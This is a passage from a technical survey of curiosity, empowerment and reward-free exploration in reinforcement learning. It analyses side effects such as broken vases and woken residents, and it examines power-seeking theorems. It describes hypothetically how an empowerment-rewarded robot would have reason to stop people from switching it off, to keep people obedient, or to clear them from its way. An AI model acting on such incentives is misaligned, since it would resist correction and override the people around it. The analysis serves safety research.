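Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), the method proposed in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, makes learning progress practical for agents that see images. It uses two neural networks:

1. A dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current observation and the chosen action. The agent records the logarithm of the mean squared error.
2. An error model studies a short queue of recent records and learns to estimate the error that the previous version of the dynamics model would have made in a given situation.
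3. The agent's reward is this estimate minus the current error.
4. At regular intervals, both networks train on the latest data.

If the agent's prediction error in a corridor falls from 0.20 to 0.10, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. In front of a random pixel, the error stays at 0.25, so the reward averages zero. Because the reward is logarithmic, a fall from 0.002 to 0.001 also earns 0.69, so an agent can be rewarded for improving predictions that were already good.

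The researchers link this reward to information gain with a theorem. If the model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain. Under a further condition, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. The theorem does not guarantee that the more informative of two observations earns more reward, although the researchers call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain.

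In the first test, an image of the digit 0 was always followed by the same image, and an image of the digit 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The LPM reward fell to zero for both transitions after about 150 training steps. With the previous section's method, which subtracts predicted variance, this took about 400 steps, and the two transitions were rewarded differently until then. A reward for novelty within the current episode, called EDT, stayed higher for the random digits.

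The second test was a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. LPM agents visited the most places in both noisy versions, reaching 1,434 when one wall displayed static and 1,340 when standing idle replaced the view with a random photograph. According to the paper's text, LPM also led in the maze without noise, but the paper's own figures put EDT slightly ahead, with 1,276 places to LPM's 1,269 or so.

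The downside of robustness is clearer in Mountain Car, where an agent drives a car in a valley. In the noisy version, the agent could take an action that froze the car and returned a random observation. The figures are the share of possible positions and speeds that each agent covered.

| Intrinsic reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
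| Novelty within the episode (EDT) | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Distance-based bonus (EME) | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| Random network distillation (RND) | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus predicted variance | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Error in inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise reduced LPM's exploration the least, but four other methods explored more without noise. With noise, LPM's lead over the disagreement method was smaller than the variation between LPM's five runs.

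In three Atari games, each played with and without noise, LPM scored highest in four of the six cases. Noise lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in UpNDown and raised it by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME, which scored highest in Space Invaders without noise, lost its entire score when noise was added. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM scored points within 20 million steps, while RND needed more than 40 million to reach a comparable score. The LPM reward shrank as the agent ran out of new places, then jumped when it entered an unfamiliar area. These experiments measured coverage and points but did not record what the agents did to their surroundings.

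### How quickly the bonus fades

The proof by Caron and colleagues that information bonuses fade, mentioned in the first section, rests on two main assumptions. The agent's prior must give some weight to models arbitrarily close to the true one, and the randomness in the world must follow a bell curve of constant width.

They also derive a rate. If the agent's states and actions have d dimensions and the true dynamics have smoothness α, the bonus shrinks in proportion to

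n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

where n is the number of observations. With d = 2 and α = 1, a tenfold reduction takes 10,000 times as much data. With d = 10, it takes a trillion times as much. This is a guarantee for the hardest worlds of a given smoothness, and an agent that chooses its observations well may do better. But a bonus that fades eventually could still be large throughout a robot's working life.

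In their version of Mountain Car, the noise was stronger at high speed and near the bottom of the valley. Prediction error levelled off well above zero, while expected information gain kept falling towards zero. Agents that planned ahead with the information bonus reached the goal in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 8 of 20 for agents rewarded for the entropy of their predictions. Planning was essential in the constant-noise version, where an agent with the same information bonus that learned only from past experience never reached the goal within the 1,000 steps allowed.

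### When the agent misjudges its own learning

An agent with a large neural network cannot compute its posterior exactly. It usually uses an ensemble instead, a handful of separately trained networks, and estimates expected information gain by how much their predictions disagree. With five networks, the estimate is at most ln 5, about 1.6 nats, per step, however much there is to learn. If all the networks share a mistake, their predictions agree and the agent gets no reward for correcting it. Their predictions can also disagree about noise, as happened in the experiment with coloured spheres.

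*CIG* (2026) addresses the limited capacity of ensembles when an agent adds up information over a sequence of steps. The researchers tested rewards on twelve tasks, with and without random distractions, and only the paper's corrected reward ranked in the top group on all of them.

Designers also have to decide what the agent is rewarded for learning about. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that information about the current state of the world need not run out. An agent that knows a die is fair has nothing more to learn about the die, but it still gains ln 6, or about 1.8 nats, from seeing which face comes up on each throw. Similarly, a robot rewarded for learning a person's habits would eventually run short of reward, but one rewarded for learning where the person is now could keep earning it by watching them indefinitely.

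Slow learning can be hard to distinguish from no learning. If the error on some task halves over 10,000 updates, the LPM reward averages about 0.00007 per update, which small fluctuations would easily hide. The decimal digits of π are an extreme case. Schmidhuber notes that a short program generates all of them, but a simple statistical learner does no better than guessing. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that, under two broad assumptions about which data an agent is likely to meet, the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, measured by the complexity of the models already tried. An agent is therefore usually right to give up after a long period without a breakthrough, though it will miss some patterns.

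Forgetting has the opposite effect. A neural network that learns one room and then trains for a long time in another may forget the first. The agent is not penalized for forgetting while it is away, but it could earn learning progress by returning and relearning the room. Schmidhuber's requirement to test every new compressor on the entire history would reveal the forgetting, but it would take a lot of computation. LPM's error queue held only about a hundred recent records in most of the tests. Some training schemes reward relearning on purpose. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives agents more practice on any task where their success rate is changing, including tasks where it is getting worse.

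### Worlds with endless detail

Even a perfect measure of learning may never fall to zero if there is always more to learn. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) calls an environment open-ended if an agent can continually acquire useful information in it. But much of what an agent can learn is trivial. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that forever rearranges silverware into slightly new configurations.

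They tested the problem in Crafter, a game of gathering and crafting. They mixed 15 tasks that they considered interesting with 90 dull variations, such as collecting a different number of logs, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. An agent that chose tasks by learning progress ignored the impossible ones and learned 55 tasks, but only 9 of the 15 interesting ones. They then asked a language model which tasks people would find interesting and cut the weight of the others to a thousandth. With this change, the agent learned 82 tasks, including 14 of the interesting ones.

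The filter brings human judgement into the choice of what to learn, but it selects tasks by whether people would find them interesting, and people might still object to a task that interests them.

### A pattern that costs someone else

Suppose the robot delivers its box at night, in a corridor with a doorbell it doesn't need to ring. Each ring takes one step and wakes the resident with a fixed probability that the robot does not know. The robot can learn this probability by ringing the bell, but doing so ruins the resident's sleep and does not help with the delivery.

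The calculation is the same as for the coin. With β = 1, the robot rings about fifty times before it delivers the box, and with β = 0.1 it rings three times. If residents differ and the robot learns about each one separately, the reward starts over at each new door. The first ring at a new door earns 0.19β, while the hundredth at an old one earns 0.005β, so the robot has an incentive to spread the disturbance across more people. A model that generalized from one resident to the next would weaken this incentive.

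A reward for information gain separates what the agent can learn from what it cannot, but it has no term for harm done while learning. It may also make contact with people more likely. A robot that seeks surprise can get stuck watching television static, which keeps it away from the residents. A robot that seeks information gain gets no reward for watching static, so it has reason to look for things that respond in regular ways, as people do and as the lifelike spheres did.

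A penalty of more than 0.19β per ring would keep the robot from ever ringing the bell, since the expected reward for a ring is never higher than that. This penalty is smaller than a surprise-seeking robot might need, but the designers would have to foresee that the robot might ring doorbells before they could add it.

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment. The nearest test in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* is a maze with lava, in which too much curiosity kills the agent. LPM agents succeeded about as often as agents using the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, and more often than the other agents tested. But touching lava ends the agent's rewards, so the agent can learn from experience to avoid it, whereas the robot loses no reward by waking a resident. In 2008 Schmidhuber assumed that a better explanation of the past can only help the agent, "ignoring the possibility that curiosity may actually be harmful".

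### Curiosity that ends with an answer

People are often curious about one particular thing and lose interest once they find it out, which psychologists call specific curiosity. For example, a person who wonders what is written on the far side of a mug turns the mug around, reads the writing and moves on. Ady, Günther and colleagues (2022), in *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning*, argue that ordinary intrinsic rewards don't capture this kind of curiosity, because rewarding an agent for reaching a situation encourages it to go back there.

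They built a simple agent that behaves this way in an 11-by-11 grid. Whenever the agent visits the central square, the program picks a random target square from a row near the top. A temporary set of values then leads the agent straight to the target and disappears when it arrives. A permanent set of values records the agent's lasting preferences. Over 30 trials of 5,000 steps each, the targets gained little lasting value. The central square gained the most, and the agent returned to it more and more directly. The researchers programmed both what made the agent curious and what would satisfy it, so the experiment does not show how an agent could recognize a question or its answer for itself.

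Satiation of this kind would limit repeated side effects. A robot that wants to know whether the bell wakes the resident may need only one ring, compared with fifty under information gain with β = 1. It would need more than one to learn how often the bell wakes the resident, so the number of rings depends heavily on what the designers count as an answer. Satiation does less to prevent harm the first time. A robot that wants to know what a letter contains has already intruded by the time it is satisfied, and one that heads straight for its answer may knock over a vase on the way.

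Satiation also does not limit the number of questions. Ady and colleagues designed their agent to seek out places that make it curious, a property they call voluntary exposure. In a building with a hundred doorbells, such a robot might ring each one only once, but it would have a reason to visit them all. To prevent that, its designers would have to restrict which questions it may pursue or remove its learned preference for finding new ones.

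## Empowerment: rewards for control over the future

A reward for learning fades once a robot has learned, for example, how often a doorbell wakes a resident, but a reward for control need not fade. An agent rewarded for empowerment, the usual measure of control, therefore has a lasting reason to change anything that limits its options, including people in its way.

### What the agent could do

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. They treated the world as a communication channel: the agent sends a sequence of actions into it and reads the result from its sensors. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information that n actions can carry into the state the agent observes afterwards:

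Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Sₙ | s)

Here s is the current state, A₁ to Aₙ are the actions, and Sₙ is the state n steps later, as far as the agent's sensors can register it. The maximum is over all probability distributions from which the agent could draw its action sequence.

If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Suppose a robot on an open floor divided into square cells can move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. It can end up in five cells after one step, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. After two steps it can be in any of 13 cells, which gives about 3.70 bits.

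The maximum in the formula means that empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what it does. If the robot always moves north, its actions are predictable and carry no information, but its one-step empowerment is still 2.32 bits. Similarly, a robot is rewarded for holding the key to a room even if it never goes in. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses a different quantity, "effective empowerment", the mutual information under the policy that the agent actually follows. By that measure, the robot that always moves north would score zero.

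Empowerment also differs from curiosity. *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning* (Magrans de Abril and Kanai, 2018) describes them as opposite flows of information, with curiosity bringing information from the environment into the agent and empowerment measuring what the agent can send out. According to *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), an empowerment-driven agent can be satisfied with a highly empowered state even when it knows little about its surroundings. It may therefore stay in a familiar hall that a curious agent would leave.

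The two drives can still work together, because an agent needs a model of the world to calculate its empowerment. Magrans de Abril and Kanai let a curious agent learn a predictive model, then used that model to compute rewards for an empowerment-driven agent. Without enough exploration, an agent may mistake an unfamiliar room for one it cannot control, and avoid it.

An agent rewarded for empowerment gains nothing from the noisy television, because its actions do not affect the picture. A button that switches to a random channel provides at most 1 bit of empowerment, since the new picture shows only whether the agent pressed it. But a keypad that can call up any of 1,024 pictures provides about 10 bits. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, standing at the keypad forever is worth about 1,000β, compared with 0.923 for delivering the box, so the robot would abandon its delivery if β were above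 about 0.001.

### A person in the next cell

Suppose a person stands in the cell to the robot's east, and the robot cannot push past. Moving east then has the same result as staying still, so the robot's five actions lead to only four outcomes, and its empowerment falls from 2.32 bits to 2. If the person moves aside, the robot gains 0.32β in reward per step, for a discounted total of as much as 32β with γ = 0.99 if the person never returns.

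The reward is the same whether the robot asks the person to move, startles them or shuts them in another room, and it would be the same if a chair were in the way instead. On an open floor, the robot could also regain the full 2.32 bits by taking one step away from the person. The loss is smaller when the robot looks further ahead, because it can walk around the person. It falls to 0.24 bits over two steps and 0.18 over three.

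In a corridor, the robot may have no way around a person. If it stands at the closed end of a corridor sixteen cells long and looks fifteen steps ahead, it can reach all sixteen cells, so its empowerment is 4 bits. A person standing in the next cell reduces this to zero, which Salge and colleagues treat as equivalent to the agent's death. The incentive to move people is therefore strongest in doorways and narrow passages.

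An unpredictable person lowers the robot's empowerment. If someone is in the neighbouring cell half the time, and the robot cannot tell when, its one-step empowerment is log₂ 4.25, or about 2.09 bits. The loss is nearly three-quarters of what it would be if the person never left. In their 2014 paper, Salge and colleagues likewise note that unpredictable agents act as noise and lower the empowerment of an agent interacting with them. A robot that seeks empowerment therefore has reason to keep away from an erratic person, whereas one that seeks surprise might follow them around.

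An obedient person could have the opposite effect. So far the robot has registered only its own position. Suppose it can also see a person across the room who reliably steps left at one signal and right at another. The robot now has seven possible outcomes, or 2.81 bits, more than it would have in an empty room. The robot is therefore rewarded for keeping the person nearby and obedient, whether or not the person wants to be there.

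These figures follow from the definition, and nobody seems to have tested them with people. The nearest evidence comes from simulations of several agents that maximize empowerment. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) joined two simulated pendulums with a tendon and had each maximize its own empowerment, treating the other's actions as interference. With the same objective throughout, the pendulums cooperated when they were about equally strong but formed a dominance hierarchy when one was stronger. A pendulum is a poor model of a person, but the result gives some reason for concern about robots much stronger than the people around them.

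### Agents that rebuild their world

The best-known experiments on empowerment and the environment are the 2014 block-world simulations by Salge and colleagues, loosely based on Minecraft. The agent had no task. It had twelve actions, including moving, picking up a block, putting it down and destroying it. Before each turn, for every action the agent could take, the program tried 1,000 random sequences of fifteen further actions and counted the different locations where the agent ended up. The agent then took the action with the highest count.

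The first experiment compared three bodies in a world three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the bottom five levels. After 1,000 turns, each type of agent had typically left a different landscape:

- An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and used the earth to build staircases.
- A flying agent dug out the middle of the world and destroyed the blocks, which were only obstacles to it.
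- An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually left the ground alone, because it could not have climbed out of a hole.

The non-climbing agent avoided digging but was still rewarded for being able to dig, because its empowerment included the locations below it, which it never visited. An agent may therefore leave its surroundings intact only because changing them would take away more of its options than it would add.

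Salge and colleagues also calculated how much empowerment each world would have given an agent with a different body. The climbing agent's world usually suited the other two less well, though for a while it happened to suit the flying agent too. The flying agent's world was also a poor fit for the others. An agent with a body like the climber's could have used its stairs at once. Changes an agent makes for its own benefit can therefore help others, but this depends on how similar their needs are, which the reward does not measure.

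In another experiment, a stream of deadly lava divided the world. The agent usually picked up a block, placed it over the stream and crossed to the larger side. The designers had not asked for a bridge or set a penalty for dying. The agent had more places to go after crossing, and would have had none if it died. In the last experiment, the lava spread across the ground. The agents built islands, dug covered tunnels or stopped the flow with dams and trenches, and none died in about 50 trials.

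These experiments show that rewarding an agent only for control can cause it to change its surroundings extensively. They do not show how such an agent would treat people, because each world contained only one agent and nothing belonged to anybody. The agents also had a perfect model of their world, so they made none of the mistakes that a robot would make while learning.

### Safety for whom?

The lava experiments suggest that empowerment could make an agent safer. In *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019) argue that an agent with many achievable futures can act to prevent the bad ones, so "the higher its empowerment value, the safer the agent is".

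Researchers tested the idea with a simulated ball in a box. A thick wall with two tunnels stood between the ball and the goal. The shorter route went through a narrow tunnel, where the ball often bumped into the walls and had few places to go, and the longer route went through a wider one. The ball's reward was 1 for reaching the goal plus β times its empowerment. As β increased, the ball increasingly preferred the wider tunnel, even though that route took longer.

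This is safety for the agent, and nobody else was in the box. Being able to steer could help a robot avoid a collision that would also hurt a person, but the robot's interests and the person's can conflict. Switching a robot off takes away all its options, so an empowerment reward gives it a reason to stop people from switching it off, even when it is about to hurt someone.

The same reward can protect objects. If the robot's sensors register the vase, an intact vase leaves two possible futures, since the robot can break it or leave it alone, while a broken vase leaves only one. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) argues that maximizing empowerment would discourage irreversible side effects but would also encourage interference. For example, a resident who locks a door at night reduces the robot's options, so the robot would have a reason to stop them.

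*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of some methods for limiting side effects, such as attainable utility preservation. These methods measure which options an agent's actions close off from the agent's perspective, not what people can do. Rewarding the agent for people's empowerment instead of its own would address this, but the agent could still harm anyone whose empowerment the reward left out.

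### One bit for a million homes

Amodei and colleagues discuss penalizing empowerment, which might discourage an agent from entering positions where it could easily cause harm. They suggest that a cleaning robot, for example, should perhaps not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there.

Empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control its environment, not how much its actions matter. Suppose an agent can press a button that cuts the power to a million homes. It has only two options, pressing or not pressing, so the button gives the agent at most 1 bit of empowerment. The robot on the open floor has more than twice that, though it can only move by one cell. If the agent could instead switch each home on or off separately in a single action, it would have a million bits.

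Trivial effects can also produce a large score. Amodei and colleagues imagine someone writing down everything the agent does, which gives it maximum empowerment even if it has little impact. The robot can reach 221 cells in ten steps on the open floor, so its empowerment is 7.8 bits. If it can also see a notebook in which someone records its moves, all 5¹⁰ possible sequences become distinguishable, and its empowerment rises to 23.2 bits.

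The objection applies whether designers reward empowerment or penalize it. A robot rewarded for empowerment might ignore the power button and pester someone to keep taking notes, while a robot penalized for it might avoid the note-taker but not the button. Amodei and colleagues add that a simple penalty could lead an agent to destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. They still thought better variants of the measure were worth exploring.

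### Control as an end and as a means

An agent can also seek control without any reward for it, because control is useful for other things. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied this mathematically. They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

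The expectation E is over reward functions R, and V* is the value of the best policy for each one. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2. A state where it can choose between staying and moving to one other state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. The one-step empowerments of these two states are 0 bits and 1 bit.

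Turner and colleagues' main results come from rearranging which states get which rewards. Suppose an agent must end up permanently in one of four states, one of which is being switched off. If the four rewards are all different, the "off" state gets the highest one in only a quarter of the possible arrangements. In the other three-quarters, the agent does better to avoid being switched off. They proved that, in a broad class of environments, at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set of options. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised this bound to three-quarters for avoiding shutdown in one of their examples.

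The same reasoning could apply to agents rewarded for novelty or information. Turner and colleagues mention that staying alive in Atari games helps an agent satisfy its curiosity as well as finish the game. But an agent that seeks control only as a means to other rewards will give it up when keeping it would reduce those rewards. In one of their examples, one route leads to three final states and another leads more directly to two of the same three. The first route has a POWER of 3/4 and the second 2/3, but the first is optimal for only one-third of randomly drawn reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour. An agent rewarded enough for control itself would take the first route even when it is a detour.

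Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these theorems do not establish that AI agents would disempower humanity. One objection is that a result about most rearrangements of an agent's rewards is weak evidence of how the agent will behave, because it acts on the rewards it actually has. Another supposes that designers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it can only do things like count sheep. The theorems then imply that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. Either designers can easily remove the danger this way, or a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

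Thorstad's first objection has less force against agents that designers reward for empowerment, because control is already part of such an agent's goal and we don't need to guess whether it would be useful. Dreamland might still work on such an agent. If the agent's sensors could distinguish 1,024 harmless states in Dreamland, all reachable in one step, Dreamland would be worth 10 bits of empowerment, the same as the keypad. The agent would then stay away from people, but it would also do no work.

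Neither argument shows how much control an agent would seek or at whose expense. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but acknowledge that they do not yet understand when seeking power takes it away from others. Their proofs apply to optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, and trained agents are rarely optimal.

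### Would a universal AI maximize empowerment?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that an ideally intelligent agent would seek power as a direct result of its curiosity, even when power did not immediately increase its reward.

Their starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of such an agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that it might be in and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, which would take unlimited computation. A variant called Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every plan. Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty, with weight λ, for the difference between these predictions and the optimal policy. They then show that

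variational empowerment = I − D

where I is the information that the agent's actions carry into the future, and D is the total divergence between the optimal policy and the agent's predictions. "Variational" means that the quantity is an estimate that never exceeds the true value. As the agent learns, D shrinks to zero and the estimate rises. From this, they conclude that the agent maximizes its empowerment.

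The conclusion does not follow, because an agent can improve its estimate without gaining any control. Suppose it is in a room where I is 1 bit and the gap D is 0.4 bits, so the estimate is 0.6 bits. Learning can reduce D to zero and raise the estimate to 1 bit, but I stays the same. Nothing in this process sends the agent to the next room, where I might be 3 bits.

The derivation also calculates I using the optimal policy's actions, whereas true empowerment uses the most informative distribution of actions. If the optimal policy always picks a single best action, its actions carry no information, so I is zero however many options the agent has. In addition, Hayashi and Takahashi added the penalty themselves. Setting λ to zero restores the original Self-AIXI, which has no such term to reinterpret as a drive for empowerment.

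They also treat maximizing empowerment as a form of curiosity-driven exploration, although an empowered agent can satisfy its objective by staying where it is and learning nothing. Their paper contains no experiments, and they describe their results as mainly conceptual.

Part of the argument does not depend on the proof. Hayashi and Takahashi compare two regions that offer the same short-term reward but different amounts of control. An agent with an added empowerment reward would prefer the region with more control, because its designers reward control directly. They also warn that even an AI scientist motivated purely by intellectual curiosity could come into conflict with people. Their equations do not establish this, but the argument that control is a means to other goals gives it some support, since a scientist that can keep running and has more equipment can usually learn more.

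## Exploring before any task is given

Curiosity and empowerment give an agent something to do before it has a task, but neither gives its designers a way to know when it has explored enough. In the theory of reward-free exploration, the agent has explored enough once it could plan well for any task it might later be given. Researchers have calculated how many attempts this takes, and one of their proofs also implies that the agent must cause a minimum amount of breakage while exploring.

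### A map for every possible task

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides the problem into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for many fixed-length episodes and records its states and actions, without any reward for a task. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and has to find a good policy from its records, without acting in the world again. The reward function may assign any values between 0 and 1 to states and actions, even values an adversary chose to expose gaps in the records. Designers often adjust a reward function many times before the agent behaves as they want, and the same records would work for every version.

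Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a state s and a step h. Reward the agent with 1 for being in s at step h, and with nothing otherwise.
2. Let a standard learning algorithm pursue this artificial reward for a fixed number of episodes, and store every policy it tries. Change each policy so that it picks a random action if it is in s at step h.
3. Repeat this for every combination of state and step.
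4. Draw a stored policy at random, run it for one episode and record what happens. Repeat this N times.
5. When the real reward arrives, use the records to estimate how often each action leads to each state, and plan as if the estimates were correct.

Some states are so hard to reach that the agent could never collect enough data about them. Jin and colleagues call a state δ-significant at step h if some policy reaches it then with a probability of at least δ, and their guarantee covers only significant states. They set δ = ε/(2SH²), where S is the number of states, H is the number of steps per episode, and ε is the loss of total reward the designers will accept. With ten states, ten steps and ε = 1, the threshold is 1 in 2,000. Leaving out the other states changes the estimated value of any policy by at most ε/2, because no single reward is above 1. For the same reason, the algorithm treats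 rare disasters as negligible, so the agent doesn't have to learn what causes a fatal accident if no policy could cause it more than once in 2,000 episodes.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs at most about

H⁵S²A/ε² + H⁷S⁴A/ε

episodes, where A is the number of actions. Jin and colleagues also proved that any algorithm with the same guarantee needs at least about S²AH²/ε² episodes. An agent that knows its reward from the start needs only about SAH²/ε², so not knowing the task multiplies the work by the number of states. To see why, suppose an action leads at random to one of many final states. An agent that knows the reward only has to learn how much the action earns on average. Without the reward, it has to learn the probability of every final state, because a later task could favour any combination of them.

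Later work has closed most of the gap between the two bounds. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) reduced the upper bound to about S²AH⁴/ε². Its agent goes where its estimates could be most wrong, judged by an error limit that shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n visits, much like a count bonus. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proved that S²AH³/ε² episodes are necessary when the world's behaviour can change from step to step, a lower bound that matches the best known algorithm. Naming a limited set of possible rewards in advance lowers the bound by a factor of S. Other researchers replace the list of states with d numerical features and assume that the probability of each next state depends linearly on them. For these models, *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and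 colleagues, 2022) reduced an earlier bound of d³H⁶/ε² to d²H⁵/ε² and showed that about d²H²/ε² episodes are necessary even if the agent knows the reward.

### Four hundred broken vases

The breakage follows from what Jin and colleagues prove about the agent's records. Let P be the highest probability with which any policy can be in state s at step h and take action a. Let μ be the probability that a recorded episode includes the same event. With high probability, every significant state satisfies

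μ ≥ P/(2SAH)

for every action. The denominator comes from the steps of the algorithm. There are SH combinations of state and step, and each supplies an equal share of the stored policies. The policies trained for a given combination reach it, on average, at least half as often as the best possible policy would. Once there, they choose among the A actions at random.

Suppose a robot's room has ten states, the vase is broken in one of them, and some policy can always reach that state by the tenth and last step. With four actions, 2SAH is 2 × 10 × 4 × 10 = 800. Over 80,000 recorded episodes, the agent will take each action in the broken-vase state at the last step at least 80,000 / 800 = 100 times on average. Across the four actions, an average of at least 400 episodes will end with a broken vase.

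The true number is probably much higher. If the robot can break the vase with its first move, the policies trained to reach a broken vase at each step from 2 to 10 all contribute. They make up nine-hundredths of the stored policies and break the vase at least half the time, which raises the minimum to 3,600. The agent also breaks vases while learning these policies, before it starts recording. And 80,000 episodes is small by the theory's standards. With ε = 1, the first term of the upper bound alone is 40 million episodes, and the simpler minimum of 1 in 200 would then mean 200,000 broken vases.

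The argument that a robot with a novelty bonus would break the vase depended on the weight β and on what else in the room was new. Here, a theorem implies that the vase will be broken if the list of states distinguishes a broken vase from an intact one.

A linear model can weaken this conclusion, because Wagenmaker and colleagues' agent can generalize to states it has not visited. A robot that has broken a glass vase might not need to break a porcelain one to predict the result. But the agent still has to collect data in every direction of the feature space it can reach with reasonable probability. If one of the features measures breakage, the robot will probably need to break something.

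### Rooms without a restart button

In a simulator, 400 broken vases have no lasting effect, because each episode starts with the vase intact. In a laboratory, someone could replace the vase each time. Kaufmann and colleagues mention that an early algorithm of this kind, from 1994, also relied on a "restart button", which later researchers considered a limitation.

A shared room has no reset button. Once the robot breaks the only vase, every later episode starts with the pieces on the floor. The robot can also no longer reach the states in which the vase is whole, so it can't collect the data that the proof requires.

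People are a harder problem than vases because restoring the room does not undo the effects on them. If one of the ten states is "the resident is awake", the same calculation gives at least 400 disturbed nights.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying dilemma as "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions, and one leads to high reward forever while the other leads to low reward forever. If the agent knows nothing about either action, it cannot find out which is which without risking permanent failure. Under a related theorem, an agent that explores thoroughly enough will eventually destroy itself in a dangerous world. To guarantee anything better, designers have to give the agent some information or help before it starts.

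### A cap on expected cost

The usual approach is to add a second signal, a cost, and limit how much of it the agent may incur. If c(s,a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, a policy π is safe when

E[c(s₁,a₁) + … + c(s_H,a_H)] ≤ τ

where the expectation is over episodes in which the agent follows π, and τ is the cap. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, applied this cap during reward-free exploration. Their method, SWEET, requires the designers to supply the cost function and a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the cap by a known margin κ. For the robot and the vase, standing still would do. A car on a motorway needs a more capable baseline.

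The agent begins by following the baseline, estimating how its world behaves and how wrong these estimates could be for any policy. It then treats a policy as safe only if the estimated cost plus the possible error is no more than τ. Among the safe policies, it chooses the one it is most uncertain about, and it stops when little uncertainty remains. In the version for a finite set of states, the uncertainty comes from a bonus proportional to 1/N after N visits, so the agent is in effect a count-based explorer with a cap on cost. With high probability, it stays within that cap in every episode.

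An agent that stays under the cap can still break things, because the cap applies to an average. Suppose breaking the vase counts as 1 toward that average and the cap is 0.05. A policy that breaks the vase in one episode out of twenty is then safe by definition, and over 80,000 episodes the agent could break 4,000 vases without violating the cap. The method depends on this allowance, which lets the agent follow the baseline most of the time and try something unknown with a small probability.

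A stricter cap also slows exploration. The bound on the number of episodes contains a factor of 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the cap and the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. If the robot can avoid breaking the vase altogether, Δ equals the cap τ, and a cap of 0.05 multiplies the bound by at least 400. Halving the cap at least quadruples the bound, so the total number of breakages that the cap allows at least doubles. According to the paper's title, safety requires "nearly no additional" data, but this is true only of how the number of episodes grows as ε shrinks. The bound describes the worst case, and a real agent might finish much sooner.

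A cap of zero would ban breakage outright, but the proof does not cover that case, because it requires a baseline whose expected cost is below the cap, and no expected cost can be below zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that a positive cap "effectively permits some violations" and that researchers should work on the zero-cost problem instead. That seems right for harms that should not be allowed even occasionally, such as serious injuries. For minor harms, such as briefly blocking a corridor, a cap on the average may be acceptable.

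### Constraints that apply only afterwards

In *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021), the agent explores without any constraint and applies the constraints only when it plans. It does not need a baseline policy or a cost function in advance. After exploring, it receives sample measurements from its recorded episodes of every quantity the designers want to constrain, such as energy use or breakages. It then repeatedly weights these quantities, plans for the weighted sum, tries the resulting policy for one episode and adjusts the weights. The final policy picks at random among the policies the agent has tried, and its expected results come within ε of the best any policy can do at meeting the constraints.

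The two methods prevent different harms. Under Miryoosefi and Jin's method, the finished robot can respect a limit on breakages, but it may have broken any number of vases while exploring, because the method does not guarantee safety during exploration, as Huang and colleagues point out. The trial episodes during planning could cause further damage, because the early policies may violate the constraints.

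### Weaker assumptions and first tests

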